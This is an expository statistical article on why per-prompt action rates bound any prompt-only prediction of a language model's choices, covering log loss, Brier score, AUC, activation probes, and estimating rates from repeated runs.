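# Per-prompt action rates as the ceiling for predicting a language model's actions from the prompt alone

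## Predicting what a language model will do on a given prompt

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and it can give different decisions when the same prompt is sent many times. When someone asks Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling shoplifted, the model answers yes in 77% of runs. In the other 23%, it answers that they should keep the secret out of loyalty. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues measured these rates by sending the model the identically worded question at least 200 times while building tests for tools that analyse model reasoning.

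Someone who sees only the question can therefore at best give odds of 77 to 23. Developers and safety researchers want such forecasts for more important choices, such as whether a model will refuse a dangerous request, and want to know whether reading the model's reasoning would improve the forecasts.

A run is one complete sample from the model on a prompt. It consists of a reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before its final answer, and an action, which is the choice the run ends in. The per-prompt rate is the probability that the model takes a given action on one exact prompt under fixed sampling settings. This probability cannot be observed directly, but the action's frequency over many runs estimates it. An estimate of 77% from 200 runs has a standard error of about three percentage points.

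### Why one prompt gives several actions

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one. That token joins the text and the computation starts again on the longer text. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates:

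p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 1, the model samples the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2.

A trace may run to thousands of tokens, and each sampled token changes the text that later tokens depend on. In one of the sibling runs, the model argued that telling the parents would help the sibling correct the behaviour. In another, it raised the risk of looking like a snitch and chose to stay silent. Small differences can matter too. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) compared two traces that a small DeepSeek model wrote for the same request. The model complied in 70% of continuations when the trace began "Okay, so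 I need to" and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". Each figure rests on ten continuations, so chance could account for much of the gap. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model states a probability after reasoning about a case, answers that share the same opening stretch of reasoning agree more closely than answers that follow different stretches on the same case.

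A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 completions of a single prompt at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for 102 tokens and then split over whether Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" or "New York City". They differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the top-scoring token when two are nearly tied. Once the engineers made the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

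The rate at which a model takes an action on a given prompt depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often models solved individual coding, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions at 16 to 38 different temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples at each. Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns. Either the success rate started at 1 at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose, or it started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell. A model may therefore never solve a question at one temperature but solve it fairly often at another.

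So anyone who quotes a rate has to quote the settings with it. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the sibling example's model, recommends a temperature of 0.6 for its reasoning mode, along with two filters that discard unlikely tokens before one is drawn. Ivanova and colleagues used 0.7, so the 77% applies to that temperature. Researchers can't set the temperature on some newer models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature the user sets. Users also can't always turn reasoning off to see what the model would do without it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list reasoning as always on for Claude Fable 5.2. Such models still have action rates, but only under the settings the provider has chosen.

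Wording matters at least as much, so a rate measured on one wording is poor evidence about the rate on another. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, added short cues to forced-choice questions, such as a sentence stating the user's preference. The cues moved choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark, while repeating the unaltered questions moved them by 1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, a sentence saying which group a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour lowered a rate from 47% to 2%, and naming the other group instead raised it to 95%. These rates pool many related questions, so the rates for some individual prompts must have moved by more than the average and others by less.

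### Turning a run into an action

Each run produces text, which the researcher classifies as an action by fixing a set of categories in advance and applying a rule to every run. Kortukov and colleagues used several rules. For multiple-choice questions, a script looked for the letter of the chosen option. For dangerous requests, a second language model judged whether the answer complied or refused. To check whether a model had obeyed an instruction planted in a document, they searched the answer for a "witness" string that would appear only if the model had obeyed.

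When the judge mislabels responses, its errors can look like randomness in the model. If a model always refuses a certain request but the judge misreads 5% of the refusals as compliance, the measured compliance rate is 0.05 instead of 0, as if the model sometimes complied.

### What the prompt alone could have predicted

Researchers who have thousands of runs over many prompts and want to know what the reasoning contributes often code the traces. A code is a label that a person or a model assigns to a trace, such as "appeals to honesty" or "shows an understanding of the consequences". *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) used a judge model to code traces from a list of 16 moral rationales, including saving the most lives and appealing to the law. Suppose the codes predict the action, so that runs coded for honesty end in a confession far more often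 than the rest. This correlation alone does not show that the coded values drive the decision, or even that reading the trace gives the researcher any new information about it.

But the prompt may have determined both the code and the action. Most of the questions in the set that contains the sibling dilemma come from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas built with GPT-4. Each dilemma has two possible actions and a list of the values that go with each action. If a friend cooks a dish you dislike, for example, eating it goes with care and declining it goes with honesty. GPT-4 produced those lists from the dilemmas before any of the models under study had answered. Someone who has read only the question can therefore predict much of what a coder will find in the traces.

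There is also evidence that the prompt often largely determines the action. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that the majority outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to predict whether the model would call an external tool. The classifiers scored above 90% in all four pairings of model and benchmark before the model had written any reasoning. Because those activations depend only on the prompt, the classifiers are prompt-only predictors, meaning that they use nothing produced during the run. The prompt may determine refusals and tool calls more than it does other actions, and the reasoning trace has more room to affect the action in a dilemma with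 a 77–23 split.

To work out how much of the codes' success was possible from the prompt alone, the researcher needs a measure of uncertainty and a way to score forecasts.

### Entropy, mutual information and two scores

Take four prompts that come up equally often, each with a yes-or-no decision. The model's rates of yes are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Prompt | Rate of yes | Entropy (nats) | Variance |
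|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.380 | 0.125 |

The average rate, 0.40, is the base rate: the frequency of yes over all prompts together.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. For an action A with probabilities p(a),

H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A certain outcome has entropy 0, and an even split between two actions has entropy ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum for two actions. The sibling question has entropy −0.77 ln 0.77 − 0.23 ln 0.23 = 0.539 nats. In the four-prompt example, someone who doesn't know which prompt the model received can predict only from the base rate, so the entropy is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.673 nats.

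Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once something else is known. Writing X for the prompt,

H(A|X) = Σ p(x) H(A|X = x)

which here is (0 + 0.500 + 0.693 + 0.325)/4 = 0.380 nats. This quantity is the within-prompt entropy.

Mutual information is the drop from the first figure to the second, the uncertainty about the action that knowledge of the prompt removes:

I(A;X) = H(A) − H(A|X) = 0.673 − 0.380 = 0.293 nats

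That is 44% of the original uncertainty. The other 56% is still there for somebody who knows the four rates exactly.

Log loss scores a single forecast as −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the action that occurred. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 for yes has a loss of 0.105 if the model's answer is yes and 2.303 if it is no. On prompt 4, where 0.9 is the true rate, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, which is the entropy of the prompt. The average loss equals the entropy for any forecaster who always gives the true probability. Over the four prompts, the average loss per run is 0.673 for a forecaster with only the base rate and 0.380 for one with the per-prompt rates.

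The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (q − y)², where q is now the forecast probability of yes and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The same forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 after a yes and 0.81 after a no, so its average on prompt 4 is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The two scores differ greatly for overconfident forecasts. If the forecast probability of yes is 0 and the outcome is yes, the log loss is infinite, but the Brier score is only 1.

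### Variation across prompts and within one

The Brier score leads to a second way of dividing the uncertainty, in terms of variance. For a yes-or-no action with rate p the variance is p(1 − p), which is also the average Brier score of a forecaster who knows p. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the standard split to benchmark results: the total variance equals the variance of the average score across questions plus the average variance from repeated sampling on one question. With p(X) for the rate on prompt X, the same rule reads

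Var(A) = Var(p(X)) + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]

In the example, the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240. The variance of the rates around their mean of 0.40 is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.25)/4 = 0.115, and the average variance within a prompt is 0.125. By this measure the prompt accounts for 48% of the variation, slightly more than the 44% that entropy gives. The two measures weight rates near 0 and 1 differently, so the percentages need not agree.

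A base rate alone does not determine this division. A model that always answers yes on 40% of prompts and never on the rest has a base rate of 0.40, and its actions are perfectly predictable from the prompt. A model that answers yes 40% of the time on every prompt has the same base rate, but knowing the prompt doesn't help predict its actions.

Codes can pick up variation between prompts or between runs on the same prompt. Suppose a coder marks every trace on prompts 3 and 4 as an appeal to honesty, and no trace on prompts 1 and 2. The model then says yes in 70% of the coded runs and 10% of the others. Guessing yes for coded runs and no for the rest is right 80% of the time, against 60% for always guessing no, and the code removes 0.205 of the 0.673 nats of log loss. But the code never varies between runs on the same prompt, so it adds nothing for someone who already knows each prompt's rate.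 That person also guesses right 80% of the time without reading any traces, and has a lower log loss, 0.380 nats against 0.468. To add anything to the prompt, a code has to differ between runs on the same prompt and reduce the remaining 0.380 nats.

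## Why no prompt-only predictor can beat the per-prompt action rate

In the four-prompt example, a forecaster who knows the true rates has an average log loss of 0.380 nats. No forecaster working from the prompts alone can do better on average, whether it is a person who has studied the model for years, a larger model, or a classifier trained on a million earlier runs. Each must make its forecast before the run starts, and the same prompt leads to yes in some runs and no in others.

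### The proof for log loss

Take one prompt on which the model says yes with probability p, and a forecaster who gives yes the probability q. A fraction p of runs end in yes and cost the forecaster −ln q. The rest end in no and cost −ln(1 − q). The expected loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Adding and subtracting the prompt's own entropy, H(p), gives

L(q) = H(p) + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

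The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true rate to the forecast, D(p‖q). It is the extra loss that comes from forecasting q when the truth is p, and it is never negative. To see why, use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Then

−D(p‖q) = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0

So D(p‖q) is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q = p. (If p is 0 or 1, one of the two terms vanishes and the conclusion is the same.) The forecaster has no influence over H(p). Averaging over prompts gives the general result:

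E[−ln q(A|X)] = H(A|X) + E[D(p(X)‖q(X))]

The smallest possible expected log loss is H(A|X), the within-prompt entropy, and only the true per-prompt rates reach it. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, defines entropy as this minimum. The same argument holds for more than two actions, with the sum taken over all of them, as *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) sets out.

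Compared with forecasting each prompt's action rate, forecasting the base rate of 0.40 on every prompt raises the expected log loss by 0.511, 0.092, 0.020 and 0.551 nats on the four prompts. The average increase is 0.293 nats, which is the mutual information between prompt and action from the previous section. Overconfidence also raises the loss, by 0.144 nats for a forecast of 0.99 on prompt 4, where the action rate is 0.9.

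Adding randomness to the forecast doesn't make it more accurate. Suppose the forecaster runs the model once on the prompt and predicts that the next run will end the same way. This is still prompt-only prediction, because it uses nothing from the run being predicted. The two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 75% over the four prompts, compared with 80% accuracy for always guessing the more common action on each prompt.

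The result holds for expected loss, so chance can reverse it in a small test. The true rate for prompt 3 is 0.5. Over ten runs, a forecast of 0.6 still has a lower log loss than a forecast of 0.5 whenever six or more runs end in yes, which happens 38% of the time. Over 1,000 runs, the 0.6 forecast has the lower loss in less than 0.1% of tests.

### Brier score, accuracy and ranking

The Brier score allows a similar argument. Write Y for the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and split the error q − Y into (q − p) + (p − Y). When the square is multiplied out, the cross term averages to zero because Y averages p. What remains is

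E[(q(X) − Y)²] = E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] + E[(q(X) − p(X))²]

The minimum is the average variance within a prompt, which is 0.125 in the example. If the forecaster predicts the base rate for every prompt, the last term becomes the variance of the rates across prompts, 0.115, and the equation becomes the law of total variance: 0.240 = 0.125 + 0.115.

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem that a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if only the true conditional probabilities optimise its expected value. Given only the prompt, those probabilities are the per-prompt action rates, so the rates are the best prompt-only forecast under any strictly proper score.

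Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. On prompt 4, a forecast of 0.999 has a worse log loss than a forecast of 0.7 (0.692 against 0.441) but a better Brier score (0.100 against 0.130). Researchers who compare two imperfect predictors should therefore say which score they used.

For accuracy, the forecaster has to name one action per prompt and is right with probability p or 1 − p, depending on which it names. Choosing the more likely action each time gives an expected accuracy of (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9)/4 = 0.80 over the four prompts, compared with 0.60 for someone who knows only the base rate and always says no. Machine-learning researchers usually state the same fact in terms of error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, estimate the lowest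 possible error of any classifier by averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p. They suggest that a classifier whose measured error is below this limit may have overfitted the test set. Likewise, if a prompt-only predictor appears to beat the true rates over many runs, the researcher should suspect that information from those runs has leaked into it.

Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, because a predictor reaches the ceiling as long as its forecast for each prompt is on the correct side of one half. In the example, it can be right 80% of the time without knowing any prompt's exact rate.

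Many studies report the area under the ROC curve, abbreviated AUC or AUROC. It is the probability that the predictor gives a random run that ended in yes a higher score than a random run that ended in no, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The true rates are optimal here as well. Take one run from each of two prompts with rates p and p′, where p is larger. The probability that the first ends in yes and the second in no is p(1 − p′). The probability of the opposite result is p′(1 − p), which is smaller by p − p′. For prompts 3 and 2, these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10. A predictor therefore does best by giving the higher score to the prompt with the higher rate, and the true rates do this for every pair. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test, to prove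 the stronger result that no predictor can correctly flag more of the yes runs than the true rates do while wrongly flagging the same share of no runs.

| Measure | Better when | Base rate only | True per-prompt rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | lower | 0.673 | 0.380 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.240 | 0.125 |
| Accuracy | higher | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AUC | higher | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The last column is the prompt-only ceiling. It is an upper bound on accuracy and AUC, and a lower bound on log loss and the Brier score.

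AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) states that a scorer is optimal exactly when it ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities. For example, forecasts of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 on the four prompts have the maximum AUC of 0.89, but their log loss is 1.37 nats, twice that of always forecasting the base rate.

### Probes that read the model before it reasons

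A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In a transformer, the design behind these language models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the last token of the prompt, the software has not yet drawn any token at random, so the activations are a function of the prompt alone. The output of a probe trained on these activations is also a function of the prompt, so the probe is a prompt-only predictor and the proof applies to it.

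A probe may predict the action better than a person who reads the prompt, since it can use computation the model has already done. But it has no access to the random draws that will make one run differ from another, so its expected log loss cannot go below H(A|X).

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes of this kind on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered two-choice questions in four tasks: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the final colon. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for training questions the model went on to answer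 yes and those it went on to answer no. A test question scored higher when its activations pointed more closely in the direction of that difference. Each task had 500 training questions and 500 test questions, and the researchers sampled the answers at temperature 0.7.

The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. It was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social judgements, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. These figures use the best layer of each model, which inflates them slightly. When Cox and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms and was considerably lower on the other tasks.

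*Therefore I am. I Think*, the tool-calling study from the previous section, did use reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token and tested them by five-fold cross-validation, in which each example is in the test set once. They tested each model on two benchmarks. Three of the four AUCs were above 0.95, and the other was above 0.90.

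In the same study, probes that read the activations about 5% of the way into the reasoning did worse than probes that read them before it began, but predictions were nearly perfect again by the end. The early dip probably occurred because the decision was harder to read at that point with a linear probe at a single position. The opening of the trace can't have destroyed information, because anyone who has the trace so far also has the prompt and can ignore the trace.

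A weak probe is therefore poor evidence that the prompt doesn't determine the action. Cox and colleagues explain the probe's low scores on logical deduction by saying that the models work out the answer during their reasoning, which fits the rise in Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 78.4% without reasoning to 88.6% with it. But the correct answer to a logic puzzle follows from the question, so someone who solved each puzzle and forecast the correct answer would predict the model's answer 88.6% of the time without seeing any reasoning. If the model's errors fall evenly on yes and no, this forecast has an AUC of about 0.89, compared with 0.778 for the probe.

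So a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer even though reading that reasoning wouldn't help a forecaster who already knows the per-prompt rate. For example, a model might always solve a long multiplication when it writes out the steps and never when it doesn't. When it writes them out, its rate of correct answers is 1, so the forecaster can't predict the action any better by reading the steps.

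Probes that read activations after the reasoning has begun are not subject to the same limit, because they can use what the model happened to write in that run. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a few reasoning tokens were enough to predict well whether the final answer would be correct. Kortukov and colleagues read activations at the end of every sentence and predicted which of two behaviours was more likely from there, with 64–91% accuracy. In the refusal example from the previous section, one opening led to compliance in 70% of continuations and another in 40%. If those were the only two openings and equally common, the per-prompt rate would be 0.55, with an entropy of 0.688 nats. Knowing the opening would cut the entropy to 0.642 nats on average, but a probe at the last prompt token could not get any of this reduction.

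### A high AUC can hide a lot of uncertainty

The AUC compares runs on different prompts, so a predictor can score above 0.9 by sorting prompts well, even when the model's action on each prompt varies from run to run. An AUC that high therefore doesn't prove that the model's action is settled before it starts to reason, though that may be true for a typical prompt.

Suppose the model says yes 10% of the time on half of the prompts and 90% of the time on the other half. A predictor that correctly identifies each prompt's half has an AUC of 0.90. The total entropy of the answers is 0.693 nats, and 0.325 nats of it, or 47%, remains within prompts. On every prompt, one run in ten goes against the usual answer, and nothing in the prompt identifies which run that will be.

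AUC values very close to 1 leave less room for uncertainty. With rates of 1% and 99%, the AUC is 0.99 and only 8% of the entropy is left. But the remaining uncertainty may be concentrated on a few prompts. If the model always says yes on 47.5% of prompts, never on another 47.5%, and half of the time on the remaining 5%, the AUC of the true rates is 0.999, even though the answer to one prompt in twenty is a coin toss. If those prompts are the hard ethical dilemmas and the rest are routine requests, the high AUC will not reflect the uncertainty in the cases that matter most.

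Some prompts in When2Call, one of the two tool-calling benchmarks, offer the model no tools. The other benchmark mixes simple requests that a supplied tool can meet with requests that no supplied tool fits. A probe can get much of its AUC by telling such prompts apart.

Both studies label each prompt with the decision from a sampled run, so an AUC of 0.90 is also ambiguous. It might come from a perfect predictor of action rates on prompts whose rates are 0.1 and 0.9, or from a mediocre predictor on prompts that each produce the same decision on every run. The researchers would have to run each prompt many times to find out which.

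### When the bound shifts or fails

The proof assumes that p is the probability of the action in the runs used to test the predictors. If the temperature or the model changes after the rates are measured, the old rates are only forecasts, and other forecasts can beat them. Suppose an update moves the rate for prompt 2 from 0.2 to 0.5. A forecast of 0.2 now has an expected log loss of 0.916 nats on that prompt, while a forecast of 0.5 has 0.693. The theorem still holds for the new rate. Sampling settings alone can have a large effect on a model's output. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rephrased sentences repeatedly. Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences than always taking the top token did, and switching between two prompt templates had a smaller effect.

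Differences in context are harder to notice because the text a user types may be only part of what the model receives. The model may also receive a system prompt from the developer, today's date, search results or notes from earlier conversations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which compares 50 responses per prompt from each of 38 models, therefore attributes the variation it measures to the interface as well as to the prompt, the model and the sampling.

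Prompt 3's rate of 0.5 could be an average over two system prompts, each used in half of the runs, with rates of 0.1 and 0.9. A researcher who doesn't know about the system prompts would measure 0.693 nats of within-prompt entropy, while one who can see them would measure 0.325. If the model mentions the system prompt in its reasoning, the trace will seem to add 0.368 nats of information about the action, but that information was already in the model's full input. Defining X as everything the model receives avoids this mistake.

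The runs also need to be independent once the prompt is fixed. Suppose a service stores its first reply to each prompt and returns it for the rest of the day. Over many days the rate on prompt 3 is still 0.5, but anyone who has seen this morning's reply can predict this afternoon's with certainty. This prediction beats the long-run rate, and it counts as prompt-only because it uses nothing from the afternoon run. Agents that share a memory or read each other's messages could cause the same problem, and it would be harder to notice.

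A random seed is the number software uses to generate its random draws. If the seed is fixed and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, the model writes the same text every time. Two hundred runs of the sibling question under one seed would be 200 copies of one run, and the measured rate would be 0 or 1 instead of something near 0.77. That rate would be correct for that seed but useless for predicting runs with any other. If the seeds vary and the forecaster doesn't know them, the ordinary rate remains the best forecast. A forecaster who had both the seed and the model could rerun the model to get the answer.

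A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed, because rounding errors on the server depend on the batch of other users' requests. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that every rate at that setting is 0 or 1. In principle, someone who knew the batch size, which is not part of the prompt, could forecast better than the per-prompt rate. Hardly anyone has that information in practice, so it is reasonable to count the effect as part of the model's randomness, provided that the runs used for measuring and those used for testing come from similar server conditions, rather than one set running on a quiet night and the other at a busy hour.

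### An oracle for old prompts only

The per-prompt rate is an oracle in the sense that no real forecaster starts out with it. A researcher can estimate it, with some sampling error, by running the prompt many times and counting how often the model takes the action. The result is a table of prompts and frequencies, much like the one that *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) used as a benchmark for theories of human behaviour.

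Such a table has no entry for a prompt that nobody has run. Using the entry for a similar prompt is risky, because adding a single sentence could change a rate substantially in the experiments by Blandfort and colleagues. To predict how a model will respond to an unfamiliar prompt, a developer needs a predictor that generalises from other prompts. Probes can do this to some extent. Cox and colleagues tested theirs on questions left out of the training, although these came from the same four tasks.

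The ceiling also exists for a new prompt, but its height is unknown until somebody samples the model. A probe with a log loss of 0.45 nats on a batch of new prompts could be close to the best possible or far from it. If repeated runs then give a within-prompt entropy of 0.38 nats, a better prompt-only predictor could lower the loss by at most 0.07 nats. Any further improvement would have to come from information that appears during the run.

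## Estimating each prompt's action rate without leaking the answer

To estimate the per-prompt rates, a researcher usually runs each prompt K times and uses the fraction of yes outcomes as the forecast for later runs. The first K runs are called reference runs, and the later runs used to score the forecast are called test runs.

### How far a frequency strays from the rate

The number of yes answers in K independent runs follows a binomial distribution, so the frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). For the four example prompts this gives:

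| Prompt | True rate | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.126 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.042 | 0.030 |

Ten runs are not many. On prompt 3 they give a frequency of 0.3 or less, or 0.7 or more, 34% of the time.

Kortukov and colleagues nevertheless used ten runs per prompt, as many researchers do when each run is long. They called a model behaviourally uncertain on a prompt if the ten runs included both outcomes, which happened on 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. The real shares are probably higher, because a prompt with an action rate of 0.9 gives ten identical outcomes 35% of the time. They also infer from ten identical outcomes that the model had effectively decided before it began to reason, but a model that complies with a request in a quarter of runs will refuse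 ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

### Actions that never turned up

Suppose the ten reference runs on prompt 4 all end in "yes". The raw frequency of "yes" is 1, so the forecast gives "no" a probability of zero. One test run in ten will end in "no", and a single such run has infinite log loss, which makes the average over the whole test set infinite. More reference runs make this rarer but cannot rule it out, because an action can always be rare enough for the sample to miss it (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025, *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*). An action with a rate of 1% is absent from 100 runs 37% of the time.

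The simplest remedy is to add half an imaginary run to each count. If k of the K runs end in yes, the forecast becomes

q = (k + ½)/(K + 1)

With 0 yes answers in 10 runs, the forecast is 0.045, and a yes in the test runs has a log loss of 3.09 nats. With 0 in 100, the forecast is 0.005 and the loss is 5.31 nats. Both losses are large but finite. Laplace's older rule adds a whole run to each count. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, gives a bound on this rule's expected excess log loss that holds for every true rate. For two actions and ten runs, the bound is ln(12/11) = 0.087 nats.

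Adding half a run to each count pulls every estimate slightly towards 0.5. If the model says yes on only 2% of runs overall, 0.5 is a strange place to pull towards, and the base rate makes more sense. Beta-binomial shrinkage does this. The researcher assumes that the true rates vary across prompts according to a beta distribution with mean m, the base rate, and estimates each rate as

q = (k + κm)/(K + κ)

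Here κ is the strength of the pull, measured in imaginary runs. *DIAG* (2026), which estimates how often different mathematics topics yield usable training pairs, applies this formula with κ fixed at a small constant. κ can also be chosen from the data, since the variance of the true rates under the beta distribution is m(1 − m)/(κ + 1). In the four-prompt example that variance is 0.115 and m is 0.40, which gives κ ≈ 1.1. With 0 yes answers in 10, the estimate is then 0.039, close to the add-half estimate. If the rates instead had a standard deviation of 0.1 around the same mean, κ would be 23 and the same ten runs would give an estimate of 0.28.

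*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) shows that shrinkage lowers the squared error for moderate rates but can raise it near 0 and 1 when the prior fits badly. In the example, with ten runs and κ ≈ 1.1, the expected squared error falls from 0.025 to 0.020 on prompt 3 and from 0.016 to 0.013 on prompt 2. It rises from 0 to 0.002 on prompt 1 and from 0.009 to 0.010 on prompt 4. The average across the four prompts still falls, from 0.0125 to 0.0113.

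Each prompt's estimate can be pulled towards its own target instead of a shared one. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a beta-binomial model to ten samples on each of 1,400 questions and centres it on a separate prediction for each question. In either case, the researcher has to set m and κ from the reference runs alone.

### The cost of a finite K

A raw frequency from K runs has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/K as an estimate of the true rate p, and it raises the expected Brier score by exactly that amount. Even the true rate has an expected score of p(1 − p), so the average Brier score in the example is 0.1375 with ten reference runs, compared with a ceiling of 0.125.

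For log loss, the excess is the divergence D(p‖q) from the previous section. This is zero at q = p, where its slope is also zero and its second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)). For small errors, then,

D(p‖q) ≈ (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p))

Replacing (q − p)² by its average, p(1 − p)/K, gives an expected excess of about 1/(2K) nats. The rate p cancels because frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less from one batch of runs to the next, but an error of a given size there increases log loss more. With m possible actions, the expected excess is about (m − 1)/(2K), and van der Hoeven and colleagues report that no estimator can have a lower worst-case expected excess, apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/K. Smoothing therefore prevents infinite losses but can't eliminate this excess.

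The approximation is rough at K = 10, where it gives a shortfall of 0.05 nats. The exact shortfalls for add-half estimates on the four prompts are 0.047, 0.045, 0.048 and 0.033, which average 0.043. The estimated baseline therefore has a log loss of 0.423 nats, compared with 0.380 for the true rates. The shortfall is about 0.005 nats at K = 100 and at most 0.0025 at the 200 or more runs per question that Ivanova and colleagues collected.

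Weather forecasters face the same problem when they run a simulation several times and use the share of runs that produce rain as its forecast probability. Ferro's *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts* expresses the expected Brier score with m simulations as the score with infinitely many plus a term A/m. Ferro's later paper, *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, shows that when m is small, always forecasting 0 can score better than using simulations that produce rain at the true rate. If that rate is 0.25, always forecasting 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while using one such simulation has 0.375. Subtracting f(1 − f)/(m − 1) from each score, where f is the share of simulations that produce rain, gives an unbiased estimate of the score with infinitely many simulations.

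A researcher can use this correction to estimate the Brier ceiling. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) argues that such corrections are appropriate when the interest is in the underlying distribution, or when forecasts come from different numbers of simulations. But the correction changes only the score and doesn't improve the forecasts for individual prompts, which the researcher needs to test whether codes add anything. For log loss, Ferro notes in his slides that no unbiased correction can estimate the score for more simulations than have already been run. The same difficulty arises when estimating entropy.

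### A code that fills the gap

The shortfall matters because it doesn't affect all predictors equally. It lets a code improve on the baseline without containing any information about the run.

In the earlier example, a model says yes in 90% of runs on half of the prompts and in 10% on the other half, so forecasting with the true rates gives a log loss of 0.325 nats. A coder finds an appeal to honesty in every trace on the first half and in none on the second. The baseline, estimated from ten reference runs per prompt with add-half smoothing, has a log loss of 0.358. A forecaster who also sees the code can tell which half a prompt belongs to, forecast 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, and lower the log loss to 0.325. The code then appears to remove a tenth of the within-prompt entropy, even though it is the same for every run on a given prompt.

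This effect can lower the log loss by at most the baseline's own excess loss, because information about the prompt can at most bring the baseline up to the ceiling. With ten reference runs, a code that lowers the log loss by 0.03 nats may only be identifying prompts, but one that lowers it by 0.15 nats must contain information about the run, assuming no leak of the kinds described below.

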